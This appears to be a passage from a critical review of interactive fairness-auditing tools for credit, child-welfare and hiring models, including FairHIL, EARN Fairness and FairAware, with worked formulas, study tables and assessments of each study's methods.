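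Three of the five metrics compare the model's decisions with a true outcome. The bank's records contain its past decisions but not whether borrowers repaid, so these metrics have the same weakness as in the Boston police study. A model that perfectly copied a prejudiced bank's decisions would pass. Statistical parity difference avoids this problem because it doesn't use a true outcome.

The officers received only one ready-made metric, a comparison of approval rates between groups, because Nakao and colleagues considered it relatively simple. It was an odd choice, since it measures group fairness and the officers cared most about individual cases. It also doesn't show conflicts between metrics, so an officer who sees only that 42% of women and 60% of men were approved cannot tell whether closing that gap would widen a gap on another metric.

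To give officers something closer to their own idea of fairness, the researchers added a builder for custom metrics. The user names the metric and combines existing features with arithmetic operators. An officer could define affordability as

(monthly income − monthly outgoings) / monthly loan payment

An applicant who earns €1,800, spends €1,200 and would repay €200 a month scores 3. Another who earns €3,000, spends €2,700 and would repay the same amount scores 1.5, despite the higher income.

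Such a score describes an applicant and does not by itself measure fairness, so the officer would still have to check whether, say, citizens and foreigners with similar scores are accepted equally often. The definition can also be unfair, as Nakao and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, current income understates what a parent on leave will soon earn.

More data scientists than loan officers said they would use the builder, mostly to add metrics that FairHIL lacked. The builder seems less suited to that purpose, because most such metrics compare rates between groups, and these can't be calculated by arithmetic on one applicant's features. According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), support for people who want to define their own criteria is still limited and hard for non-experts to use.

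### The causal graph and the panels around it

The main screen has one tab for the dataset and another for the model. A data scientist had been unsure whether figures in the mock-up described the bank's decisions or the model's, and the tabs keep the two sets of figures apart. Each tab has a *system overview* that shows the number of applications and the overall acceptance rate.

The *causal graph* takes up most of the screen. It shows how features affect one another as well as the decision, which both groups had wanted to see. Each feature is a node containing a small bar chart of acceptance rates, with a strip above it for the statistical parity difference. Protected attributes are gold, and thicker lines mark stronger relationships. In the model's tab, deeper colours mark features with more influence on the predictions. Users can hide features that don't interest them.

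Users can also mark a feature as "unfair", which turns it red for later discussion with colleagues. Unlike D-BIAS, FairHIL does not let them delete the feature and see what changes. Nakao and colleagues left mitigation out of the project, although both loan officers and data scientists had asked to remove features and relationships from the model.

Clicking on a feature opens the *feature details*, which show the feature's fairness metrics and the number of accepted and rejected applications for each value. Clicking on a line between two features shows how their values are related. The workshops had used Sankey diagrams for this, in which bands of varying width connect the values, but participants found them too complex, so FairHIL uses stacked bars.

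For features such as age, FairHIL sets the number of bars to the square root of the number of records, so 1,000 applications produce about 32 bars of 31 people each. If the true acceptance rate were 50%, chance alone would typically move a bar up or down by nine percentage points. Users looking for patterns may take such a dip seriously. One data scientist in the evaluation pointed out that acceptance rose with age except in one age band.

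The *feature combinations* panel reflects the data scientists' interest in intersectional subgroups. The user picks up to three features, and FairHIL creates a card for each combination of their values, showing its acceptance rate and number of applications. Putting the lowest rates first draws attention to possible problems, but also to tiny groups whose rates are low by chance, much like sorting the suggested subgroups in FairVis.

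### Raw data and similar applications

The *dataset* panel is a table that users can sort and filter like a spreadsheet. It is linked to the charts, so clicking on a bar brings up the applications behind it. When a user selects one application in the model's tab, FairHIL shows the weight of each feature and its contribution to the prediction:

contribution = feature value × feature weight

A feature's weight and its contribution to a prediction can differ greatly. Suppose the model gives each euro borrowed a weight of −0.00005 and each year as a customer a weight of 0.1. For someone who has been a customer for three years and wants €20,000, the loan amount contributes −1.0 and the years only 0.3. The weights alone would make the years seem far more important.

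Selecting an application also opens the last component, *compare applications*, which serves the officers' interest in individual fairness. It plots every other application by its similarity to the selected one, with accepted and rejected applications in different colours. The user can click on a similar application with the opposite result and see the two side by side, starting with the features that differ most.

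Participants in the workshops had not understood how the mock-up calculated similarity. FairHIL uses the Pearson correlation between two applicants' records a and b:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here ā and b̄ are each applicant's average across all features. The correlation measures whether two applicants' values follow the same pattern, regardless of size. If one person earns €2,000 a month and wants to borrow €10,000 and repay €200 a month, and another has twice as much of each, their correlation on these three features is 1. Putting all features on a common scale first would separate these two, but a slightly unusual applicant would still match one who is extremely unusual in the same ways. The distance used by the What-If Tool does not have this flaw. Nakao and colleagues say that other similarity measures could replace the correlation and suggest letting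 users choose.

### What participants made of it

Eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried the prototype in individual one-hour sessions. They worked through ten tasks, from setting up the data to comparing applications, and described their thoughts as they went. The table shows how many said they would use a function or commented favourably on it:

| Function | Data scientists (of 9) | Loan officers (of 8) |
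|---|---|---|
| Custom-metric builder | 7 | 4 |
| Highlighting of protected attributes | 9 | 6 |
| Highlighting of strong relationships | 8 | 7 |
| Influence of each feature on the model | 9 | 6 |
| Confidence of predictions | 4 | 3 |
| Feature weights for one application | 7 | 5 |
| Feature combinations | 9 | 7 |
| Comparison of applications | 9 | 6 |

All 17 also appreciated having the raw data. This surprised the researchers, because the data scientists in the workshops had shown little interest in individual cases.

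The officers rated the prototype slightly more useful than the data scientists did, but the difference was not significant. The groups' workload ratings on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly either. Both groups reported fairly high mental demand and effort, and felt they had performed well. Nakao and colleagues conclude that the components suit both groups. With so few participants, however, a standard significance test would detect only a gap of about one standard deviation or more. The share of data scientists is also higher than the share of officers in every row of the table. That could also be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the groups' reactions as equal.

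Five of the eight loan officers misunderstood "target", the outcome that the model predicts, and four misunderstood "sensitive features", FairHIL's name for protected attributes. They often took both terms to mean any feature that mattered to the decision. Users identify the target and sensitive features during setup, so these misunderstandings could spoil an audit. An officer who marked income as sensitive and overlooked citizenship would get a graph that highlighted the wrong feature.

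Fairness metrics puzzled both groups. The data scientists in particular asked how to calculate them and which to choose. One said the descriptions would not help him understand whether he was discriminating. Participants paid more attention to the relationships between features than to the metrics.

The loan officers found the causal graph intuitive. One said it confirmed what he knew from experience, that age mattered more than gender or citizenship. Nakao and colleagues regard this as a useful way to check a hypothesis. But causal discovery can produce wrong graphs, and users are least likely to question a graph that matches what they already believe.

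The researchers did not measure whether participants reached correct conclusions, on the grounds that fairness is subjective. The final judgement is subjective, but some steps towards it have factual answers, such as which nationality has the lower acceptance rate and whether a user has identified the target correctly. Stumpf and colleagues report that a model trained on loan records from the same bank rejected foreigners more often than citizens, and the sessions could have tested whether participants noticed such a gap. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, saying that users' understanding of the metrics was assumed rather than tested in FairHIL and other prototypes.

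The prototype was not fully working, and nobody used it to decide real applications. All participants came from one bank, which also employed two of the paper's authors, so some may have been reluctant to criticise a colleague's project. Every officer in the evaluation had at least a master's degree, and two had already heard of fair machine learning.

### Which tools meet the requirements

Nakao and colleagues mark which of the 37 requirements FairHIL and the five earlier interfaces meet. Adding up the marks gives these approximate totals:

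| Tool | Wanted by both groups (25) | Data scientists only (10) | Loan officers only (2) | Total (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairHIL | 16 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| What-If Tool | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| FairSight | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Fairness Elicitation Interface | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| FairVis | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Silva | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The What-If Tool's total is especially rough because it depends on whether setting decision thresholds counts as adjusting a model. Users can set these thresholds but cannot change the model's weights.

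FairHIL meets most of the requirements that the two groups share, but fewer than half of the full list. It meets only slightly more than the What-If Tool does, even though its designers had the list to work from. Users cannot change an applicant's details and rerun the model, for example to see whether a smaller loan would have been approved. Only the officers had requested this feature, which the What-If Tool provides. FairHIL is also not credited with meeting the officers' other request, feedback to data scientists, although marking a feature as "unfair" partly serves this purpose.

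In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) later used the officers' requirements to compare FairHIL with a new tool for lay people. FairHIL meets 14 of the 21 requirements on their list, and the new tool meets 16. They left out the requirements about causal graphs, two of which FairHIL meets, and added one about explaining when a metric indicates unfairness, which only the new tool meets. Those changes are enough to put the new tool ahead. Such tables are useful for spotting missing functions, but the totals are weak evidence of which tool is better.

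### One interface or several

Nakao and colleagues question whether loan officers and data scientists need separate tools, because the two groups wanted so many of the same things. With a shared interface, an officer who suspects a problem can show it to a data scientist on a screen they both know. One interface would also cost less to maintain than two.

Researchers in explainable AI, who study how to make models understandable, have mostly argued for separate designs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) holds that people with different educational backgrounds need very different explanations. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds that developers often prefer detailed figures for debugging, while people who use a model's output at work need something they can read quickly. People affected by the decisions need plain language about their own case. The trouble most loan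 officers had with "target", a routine term for data scientists, supports this view.

Job titles are an imperfect guide to what people need, however. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* notes that a new developer may need more structure than a senior one. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes interviews in which people switched between several viewpoints instead of keeping to that of their own job. A loan officer reviewing a whole branch's decisions needs group metrics, and a data scientist investigating a complaint needs the individual file.

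FairHIL is a compromise. The officers' setup had only one ready-made metric and no choice of model, and the researchers wrote many of the explanations with officers in mind. The evaluation therefore tested two setups with a shared core. This resembles the "layered" approach that *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) suggests for serving several audiences. FairHIL could go further by letting officers start with one metric and open the other four when they want them.

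Nobody has yet compared a shared interface with separate ones for loan officers and data scientists. A fair test would give some loan officers FairHIL and others a tool designed only for loan officers, then count how many real disparities each group found and how many it misread. For now, the evidence supports sharing most components between well-educated colleagues at one bank, provided that the wording and starting point differ between the two roles.

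Loan applicants took no part in FairHIL's workshops or evaluation. Stumpf and colleagues recommend separate workshops for groups with different backgrounds or tasks, and say their method produces "shrink-wrapped" interfaces for specific users. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022) follows that advice and presents a separate prototype for members of the public.

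## Letting lay people choose fairness measures and correct a model

Loan applicants and families under investigation have a lot at stake in a model's decisions, but few of the tools described so far give them a say. Researchers have tried to include lay people either by asking them what they consider fair, so that experts can act on it, or by letting them change the model themselves.

### Asking parents and social workers what is fair

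*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) presented the Fairness Elicitation Interface. It studied a model like the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which has scored reports to a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania since 2016 to help staff decide which ones to investigate. The real records are sensitive, so the researchers used synthetic cases, each with a prediction of high or low risk.

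The interface has three views:

- The *group view* is a bar chart that compares the model's performance across groups the user defines, with a description in words.
- The *case-by-case view* shows two children's cases side by side.
- The *similarity view* arranges all the cases by their distance from a chosen one.

In the similarity view, the distance between cases p and q is

distance = √[Σᵢ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²]

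and the user sets the weight wᵢ of each feature. If a parent thinks the wealth of a family's region is irrelevant and sets its weight to zero, two cases that differ only in wealth count as identical. Most tools leave that choice to programmers.

Eight social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, and four parents took part in 90-minute video calls. They first compared 14 pairs of cases without seeing any predictions and said whether the model should give both cases the same priority. The researchers also asked about three possible rules for each of five attributes: the child's age and sex, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's sex. Participants then looked for unfair predictions in the three views.

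| Rule for a fair model | Answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Equal false positive and false negative rates (*equalized odds*) | 67% |
| Equal shares of high-risk predictions (statistical parity) | 43% |
| No use of the attribute (*unawareness*) | 42% |

Each percentage summarises 60 answers, but most people answered the same way for all five attributes, so the table effectively contains 12 opinions. For equalized odds, eight people said yes every time and four said no. The other two rules had about five supporters per attribute, which is not far behind in such a small group. Support for equal error rates also weakened when achieving them meant making the model less accurate for one group just to match another, which most participants opposed.

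Participants also understood the questions differently. Some thought they were being asked whether a fair model must satisfy the rule, others whether satisfying it would be enough to make a model fair, and others whether someone should force the model to satisfy it. One parent rejected statistical parity because a model with unequal predictions could still be fair. Another rejected it because balancing the rates on purpose would be manipulation. Both answers count as opposition, although neither parent objected to equal rates as such.

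Half the participants wanted the model to ignore race, and one parent feared that using it would let in systemic racism. One student wanted the model to use race so that it could give priority to people of colour. Both were worried about the same injustice, but their remedies are incompatible. The disagreement depends partly on what a high-risk label leads to. The student saw the label as a way to get help, but it can also lead to an investigation that ends with the removal of a child.

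The participants all agreed on only one of the 14 pairs of cases, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five treated both equally. Some participants also called a prediction unfair when they only thought it was incorrect. One student objected to a low-risk rating for a child whose only parent was accused of substance abuse, without comparing it with any other case. In every later tool that asks people to mark decisions as unfair, a mark could likewise mean only that the person thinks the decision is incorrect.

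For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview children or parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, the families whom such a model scores. Instead, they found parents through their own social media and parent groups.

### Choosing metrics and negotiating over them

Luo and colleagues taught lay people a wider range of metrics and then had them agree on which to use. Their process, EARN Fairness, has four steps: explain, ask, review and negotiate. Its interface covers six metrics that compare groups and two that concern individuals.

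A user who selects "age" sees a bar chart for each group metric, with one rate for applicants under 25 and another for older applicants. If the chart is unclear, the user can open a view that shows each applicant as a small picture, with a green background for good credit and a red one for bad. The pictures are arranged in blocks, and the metric's formula uses the number of people in each block. A slider sets the largest acceptable gap, and metrics within that limit turn green. Users can also overrule a credit rating or a prediction and watch the metrics change.

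Eighteen people aged 18 to 47, none with a background in AI, each spent an hour with a model trained on the German credit data and ranked their three favourite metrics. Seven put *conditional statistical parity* first. It compares approval rates only among people who share a relevant feature L, such as the same type of job:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, men)

Six people chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, including two who ranked these equally. Nobody ranked plain statistical parity first, although the only ready-made metric FairHIL gave loan officers was a comparison of approval rates.

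Both leading measures can miss unfairness. One participant pointed out that employment and credit history depend on age, so comparing only people with similar histories could hide a disadvantage for the young. Another described the tool's version of counterfactual fairness as changing only the personal characteristic, which means it misses stand-ins for it, such as career breaks.

On average, participants would accept a gap of nine percentage points between groups, but their answers ranged from zero to 30. Luo and colleagues call the average stricter than the law expects, though that depends on the approval rates. The four-fifths convention allows a gap of 12 points when the better-treated group's rate is 60%, but only six when it is 30%.

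The researchers then formed three teams of six people with deliberately mixed preferences. One person did not attend. All three teams reached an agreement:

| Team | How it decided | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then a discussion when the team split three against three | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
| 2 | Presentations that changed nobody's mind, then a compromise | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
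| 3 | A debate that two members dominated | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups |

Each team settled its dispute by combining metrics. This was easy because nobody had to train a model that satisfied all of them or accept a loss of accuracy. The first team's solution is still practical because it uses each metric for a different purpose. For example, a bank could check its approval rates every month and use the individual test when a customer appeals.

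### Building new criteria

Even eight metrics may not include the one a person wants. The 26 lay people in the study *I think this is fair* (2025) chose different metrics for different features and wanted to combine or alter the metrics. For *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, researchers asked 18 people without AI training to create their own criteria for a credit model.

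The sessions lasted about 95 minutes. Participants first described fairness in their own words, then learned about eight existing metrics, and finally turned their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. A prototype had menus for combining metrics, defining new ones and setting rules about the model's features. When an idea did not fit the menus, a researcher programmed it on the spot. The participants created 47 criteria:

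| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Creditworthy people in unskilled jobs should be as likely to get a good rating as those in other jobs |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | Men and women should get good ratings equally often, and changing a person's sex should never change the rating |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Among people with bad credit and loans of up to 24 months, foreign workers should get good ratings as often as others |
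| A rule about the model's features | 18 | Credit history should count most, and sex and age should not count at all |

Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 concerned features without legal protection, such as a person's job. The largest category was rules about features, which concern *procedural fairness*, meaning how a model reaches its decisions. More than half of these rules barred certain features from training. One participant wanted to exclude sex, foreign worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone.

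Such a rule cannot guarantee equal outcomes because proxies remain, but equal outcomes may not be its purpose. An applicant can object to a bank judging her by her telephone even if this makes no difference to any group's approval rate, and none of the usual group metrics would reflect her objection.

A researcher helped participants by explaining the model, introducing the metrics and putting unusual ideas into a form the computer could check. The introduction may have steered some people towards existing metrics, although the researchers told them to treat these only as examples. All eight combinations required every part to hold at once. Participants tested them on a finished model but did not find out whether any useful model could meet their demands.

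### Changing the weights in a loan model

The loan prototype that Nakao and colleagues built for members of the public has no fairness metrics. Users look for individual decisions that seem unfair and change the weights behind them.

Twelve people from the United States, Britain and Japan who had applied for loans helped design the prototype in online workshops. They discussed four invented applications, including two with very similar details, one approved and the other refused. Participants feared that a model might rely on hidden information, so the prototype lists every feature. They also wanted to change how much each feature counted.

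The prototype uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

score = constant + Σ (weight × value)

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The model approves an application if the probability is above 50%, which means a score above zero. When a user opens an application, each feature's weight appears as a bar, with a deeper colour for features that had more effect on this decision. The user can drag a bar to suggest a different weight.

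Suppose a simpler model has three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are 1.0 for income, −1.0 for credit risk and 0.5 for years with the bank, and the constant is −0.6. Two applicants both have an income of 0.8 and a credit risk of 0.4. One is new to the bank (0.1) and the other is a long-standing customer (0.9). The newcomer's score is −0.6 + 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.05 = −0.15, so the model refuses her. The table shows what happens if a user changes one weight:

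| Change | Newcomer | Long-standing customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 (46%), refused | 0.25 (56%), approved |
| Years with the bank: from 0.5 to 0 | −0.20 (45%), refused | −0.20 (45%), refused |
| Credit risk: from −1.0 to −0.5 | 0.05 (51%), approved | 0.45 (61%), approved |

A user who thinks loyalty to a bank should not matter would choose the first change. It makes the two applicants equal, but the model then refuses both. The second change gets the newcomer her loan, although it has nothing to do with being new. If most foreign applicants are newcomers, both changes also affect the gap between foreigners and citizens, even though the user changes nothing about nationality.

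### The online study

Nakao and colleagues trained the prototype's model on loan applications from a bank, using 26 features. The model's disparate impact ratio for foreigners was 0.72, compared with 0.85 in the bank's own decisions, so the model had widened the existing gap. They recruited participants online, gave them 20 minutes to explore 300 applications and analysed the results from 388 people. More than half had some programming experience or some familiarity with AI or statistics, so they were not typical lay people.

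Participants marked 24% of decisions about foreigners as unfair, compared with 16% of decisions about citizens. Nakao and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed the problem with nationality. However, 58% of the "unfair" marks were for approved citizens and only 14% were for refused foreigners. Some participants may have thought the bank favoured citizens, but others may have thought it was lending to people who could not afford the loan. Affordability was the criterion participants mentioned most often afterwards.

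Of the 388 participants, 230 suggested new weights, for about four applications each. The researchers averaged the suggestions and recalculated the decisions, which raised the ratio to 0.81, just above the usual minimum of 0.8. When they applied each person's changes separately, half of the 230 sets of changes narrowed the gap, raising the ratio to 0.91 on average, and the other half widened it, lowering the ratio to 0.63. Nakao and colleagues do not report how accurate the corrected models were.

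The two halves did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they weighted other features differently. People who lowered the ratio gave credit risk an average weight of −1.0, while those who raised it were more lenient, at −0.81. Those who lowered it also tended to reward years with the bank (0.19), while the others counted them slightly against the applicant (−0.21), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The most likely explanation is that foreigners in the data had worse risk ratings and had been with the bank for less time. A participant could reward years with the bank for sensible reasons and harm foreigners without knowing it, because the prototype did not show the effect of a change.

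Nakao and colleagues also compared cultures. They assigned each participant their country's scores on Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then split participants into high and low groups on each. People from countries with high *uncertainty avoidance*, or discomfort with ambiguity, marked 7.4 decisions as unfair on average, compared with 4.5 in the low group. People from less "indulgent" countries, where society is less supportive of enjoying life freely, also marked more decisions as unfair. Every group's suggestions raised the disparate impact ratio, to between 0.79 and 0.89.

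Five of the 18 comparisons of how groups judged decisions were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Some of the differences are probably real, but culture may not be the cause. A country's score does not measure an individual's values, and countries differ in their banks and in who signs up for online studies. Because 345 of the 388 participants were from Europe, the study provides little evidence about the rest of the world.

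### Retraining a model on lay feedback

A weighted sum is easy to correct by hand. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, collected lay feedback on a more complex model, which combines many decision trees, and measured the results with several metrics. In their first study, 58 people spent 20 minutes examining loan decisions. They marked decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also adjusted the importance of features. The researchers used this feedback as follows:

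1. They added the marked applications to the 70,000 in the training data. If a participant had called a decision unfair, they reversed it.
2. They adjusted the weights of all the records so that the original ones would not drown out the feedback.
3. In one version, they also gave the training software the participants' feature weights.
4. They retrained the model and tested it on 30,000 other applications.

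They did this once with everybody's feedback together and once for each participant separately.

Reversing a decision because someone calls it "unfair" is a crude way to interpret the word. Someone may agree with a bank's refusal but call it unfair because the bank considered whether the applicant owned a car. The retrained model would then learn to approve similar applicants, which this person did not want.

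The table shows the effect of combining all the "unfair" marks, without the feature weights. The ideal value is 1 for the first metric and 0 for the others.

| Metric | Sex | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Average odds difference | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
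| Predictive parity difference | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.08 |

The first three metrics improved slightly and predictive parity got slightly worse, a common conflict when groups have different base rates. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. Most of the changes are too small to matter to applicants, and the ratio for age remained far below 0.8. Taka and colleagues did not compare the results with a model retrained on random feedback, so retraining alone could account for some of the changes.

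Results from the separate models again differed greatly between participants. About a quarter of the participants lowered the disparate impact ratio for sex. Measured by average odds difference, almost everyone narrowed the gap between men and women, but most widened the gaps for marital status and age. Participants' own age, sex and ethnicity did not explain the differences.

Because the first group could not see the effect of their feedback, Taka and colleagues ran a second study with 66 people. This time the model retrained after each response, and the screen showed the new accuracy, disparate impact ratio and average odds difference. Participants could undo their last change.

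Seeing the metrics did not lead to better scores. When the researchers combined everyone's "unfair" marks, the disparate impact ratio improved from 0.71 to 0.75 for marital status, but fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for sex and from 0.68 to 0.63 for age. When they also included the feature weights, all three ratios fell below their original values, to 0.69 for marital status, 0.78 for sex and 0.53 for age. Many participants found the screen complicated or felt rushed, and 35 said they had relied at least partly on intuition. Everyone also saw the applications in the same order, so the combined data contained many repeated and possibly contradictory judgments of the same applicants.

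Many participants were probably not trying to improve these metrics. In the first study, 39 people changed the weight of car ownership, cutting it by 63% on average, while only 28 changed the weight of sex. Those who adjusted income or home ownership roughly quadrupled its weight on average, which makes sense if they believed a fair lender should look at what people can afford. But young applicants have had less time to build up an income or buy a home, so this change could lower their approval rate and make the age metrics worse.

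### Editing a decision tree

*FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users correct a neural network by editing rules instead of weights. The network predicts the next step in a process, such as a patient's treatment. The software trains a decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions, to imitate the network. The user removes an unfair branch or has the software rebuild it without the protected attribute. The software then uses the edited tree to relabel the training data and trains the network further on the new labels. The user can extract a new tree to check the result and repeat these steps.

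A user can object to the use of an attribute in one decision and accept it in another. In a simulated cancer-screening process, sex rightly determines whether a patient has a prostate or a breast examination, but the network has also learned to refuse screening to some women. The user can remove the second rule and keep the first, whereas deleting sex from the data would remove both.

Möhrlein and colleagues have not tested FairLoop with users. They designed it for domain experts who do not program, and a lay person might not know which medical distinctions are legitimate. FairLoop has no fairness metrics, so users can judge their edits only by reading the next tree, which gets harder as the trees grow.

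### Whose judgement counts

One argument for consulting lay people is that fairness is a question of values, on which data scientists have no special authority. Another is that lay people may notice practical problems that developers miss. Cheng and colleagues cite a scheduling tool for Boston's schools that would have cut the cost of buses and improved racial equity. It failed to account for families with children at several schools, a problem parents could have pointed out early on, and the city did not adopt it.

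Nakao and colleagues acknowledge the main objections. Lay people may lack technical knowledge or be prejudiced, and fairness may be a right that should not depend on who is consulted. They reply that specialists currently make these decisions alone, and that lay people should contribute to them without being the only judges. This reply is convincing for a question such as whether car ownership should affect a loan decision, but less so for discrimination, because minorities need protection most when the majority sees nothing wrong.

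When people disagree, every way of combining their views has a drawback. Averaging can produce a model that nobody asked for. In the loan study, the two halves' weights for years with the bank nearly cancel out, so a model built on their average would give the feature almost no weight. In a vote, the people whom the model harms can be outvoted, and negotiation favours those who argue well, as the third EARN team found. No method can represent people who do not take part, such as the families missing from the child-welfare study.

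Taka and colleagues discuss ignoring "bad actors" whose feedback repeatedly makes a model less fair, but they recognise that who counts as a bad actor depends on the metric. In their second study, the participants' separate models had a smaller average odds difference for age than the original model but also a lower disparate impact ratio. The typical participant therefore made the model fairer to the disadvantaged age group by the first metric and less fair by the second. If a bank consults the public because it does not know which metric is right, it cannot use one of those metrics to decide whose feedback to keep.

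If the law restricts the gap between groups, a bank still has to measure that gap, whatever participants think of it, and can warn them when a change would break the rule. Within the legal limit, it would be fairer to judge feedback by what each person was trying to achieve. If someone wanted car ownership not to count, the bank could check whether applicants who differ only in car ownership now receive the same decision. The 2026 study collected people's aims in a form that a computer can check, and Taka and colleagues retrained models on people's feedback, but neither study did both.

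## FairAware: testing whether non-experts understand fairness measures

The designers of FairHIL, EARN Fairness and similar prototypes assumed that users understood fairness metrics. Verheyden and colleagues tested this assumption on 70 people from both sides of the hiring process, using a dashboard called FairAware.

Other researchers had already tested, without a tool, whether non-experts understood fairness metrics. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained a fairness rule to people in an online survey and asked them to apply it, mostly to hiring. In the larger of two studies, 349 people each learned one of four rules, such as equal true positive rates, and scored 53% on average. FairAware's study added a comparison between people's understanding and what they could do on the screen.

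### The dashboard

FairAware audits an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The algorithm calculates what share of a vacancy's required skills a person has, then either suggests the vacancy or does not. An unfair algorithm here gives some groups fewer suggestions than others.

Verheyden and colleagues designed the dashboard with a company of over 15,000 employees. They met its staff regularly and interviewed inclusion experts, human-resources (HR) employees and a job seeker. The dashboard has four metrics, three of them under new names:

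| Name on screen | Usual name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Statistical parity difference | A group's suggestion rate minus the average rate |
| Impact ratio | Disparate impact ratio | A group's suggestion rate divided by that of the best-treated group |
| Consistency | Consistency | The share of a person's nearest neighbours who got the same recommendation |
| What-if fairness | Counterfactual fairness | The share of people whose recommendation would change if, say, their gender did |

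Group balance differs slightly from the usual definition because it compares a group with the average for everyone rather than with another group. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the gap is half as large as under the usual definition. What-if fairness is harder to interpret. The algorithm uses only skills, so changing a person's gender alone could never change a recommendation. Verheyden and colleagues do not explain whether the tool also adjusts the skills.

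The home page lists the three groups with the worst results, and users can search for others, including combinations such as women aged 18 to 33. The tool hides results for very small groups, because two of the five people interviewed about an early version had treated such figures as reliable. An information page explains each metric with an example.

The causal page shows a graph that connects the attributes with one another and with the skills score, using thicker lines for stronger relationships. Users can mark a line as unacceptable, but this changes nothing elsewhere in the tool. Despite the page's name, Verheyden and colleagues describe the lines as correlations, so a line between gender and work experience does not show that one affects the other.

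### One overall score

FairAware also gives each group an overall fairness score. It converts the four metrics to a common scale on which higher is better, multiplies each by a weight the user has chosen, and adds them up. The conversion formula is unpublished, so the last column of this example uses a simple invented one. Suppose the algorithm suggests a vacancy to 24% of women and 36% of men, and there are equal numbers of each:

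| Metric | Result for women | Converted to a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 24% − 30% = −6 points | 94 |
| Impact ratio | 24% / 36% = 0.67 | 67 |
| Consistency | 0.85 | 85 |
| What-if fairness | 4% would change | 96 |

With equal weights, the score for women is (94 + 67 + 85 + 96) / 4, or about 86%. That looks reassuring, even though the impact ratio of 0.67 is well below the usual minimum of 0.8. If a user gives the impact ratio 70% of the weight and the other metrics 10% each, the score falls to 74%, although neither the algorithm nor its suggestions to women have changed.

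A single number is easy to misread. One person interviewed during the design thought a score of 77% meant that the algorithm treated 77 out of 100 people fairly. In response, Verheyden and colleagues explained the calculation more explicitly and kept the four separate results next to the score.

On an experiment page, users set the weights and can move the boundaries between groups. The boundaries can affect the result as much as the weights do. In the study's data, people aged 54 and over have two fewer skills than others. If a user creates one group for everyone aged 34 to 67, only about 41% of its members have this disadvantage, so the group's average shortfall is 0.8 skills instead of two.

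### How the study worked

Verheyden and colleagues invented 10,000 job seekers and 34 vacancies, so they knew which biases the data contained. Each vacancy required 10 to 12 skills from a list of 18. Women were more likely to have a gap in their employment history and had two fewer skills on average. Someone with ten of the 18 skills has, on average, 56% of those a vacancy requires, and someone with eight has 44%. People who did not speak the local language were slightly less likely to have a higher level of education. But the published formula for matching people to vacancies does not include education, so it is unclear how this third bias would affect the suggestions.

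The researchers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online. To qualify, HR employees had to answer at least three of five questions about their field correctly. After a nine-minute tutorial, participants had three tasks:

1. Choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group that experienced the most bias.
2. Set the weights to reflect their own idea of fairness.
3. Find another attribute that might have influenced the bias from the first task.

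The tasks took about 17 minutes on average, in a session that lasted 71 minutes.

The researchers measured *felt understanding* by asking participants afterwards how far they agreed with four statements, such as "It is easy to follow what the system does". They measured *actual understanding* with a test before and after the tasks. For example, they asked what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, and what would happen to an overall score of 77% if group balance went from 1.3% to −20% and nothing else changed. The score would fall, because the group would be further from the average. Six of the nine test questions required written answers.

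### Naming the worst-treated group

In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants named the right group:

| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| Correct group | 42 |
| Unclear, typically "gender" instead of "female" | 14 |
| Wrong because it was too vague | 8 |
| Wrong group | 4 |
| A metric instead of a group | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 |

Only four people named the wrong group. Most of the others had trouble with the question, often because they confused an attribute with a group. Five loan officers who tested FairHIL had similar difficulty with the word "target". Clearer wording might therefore raise the success rate without improving anyone's understanding of fairness.

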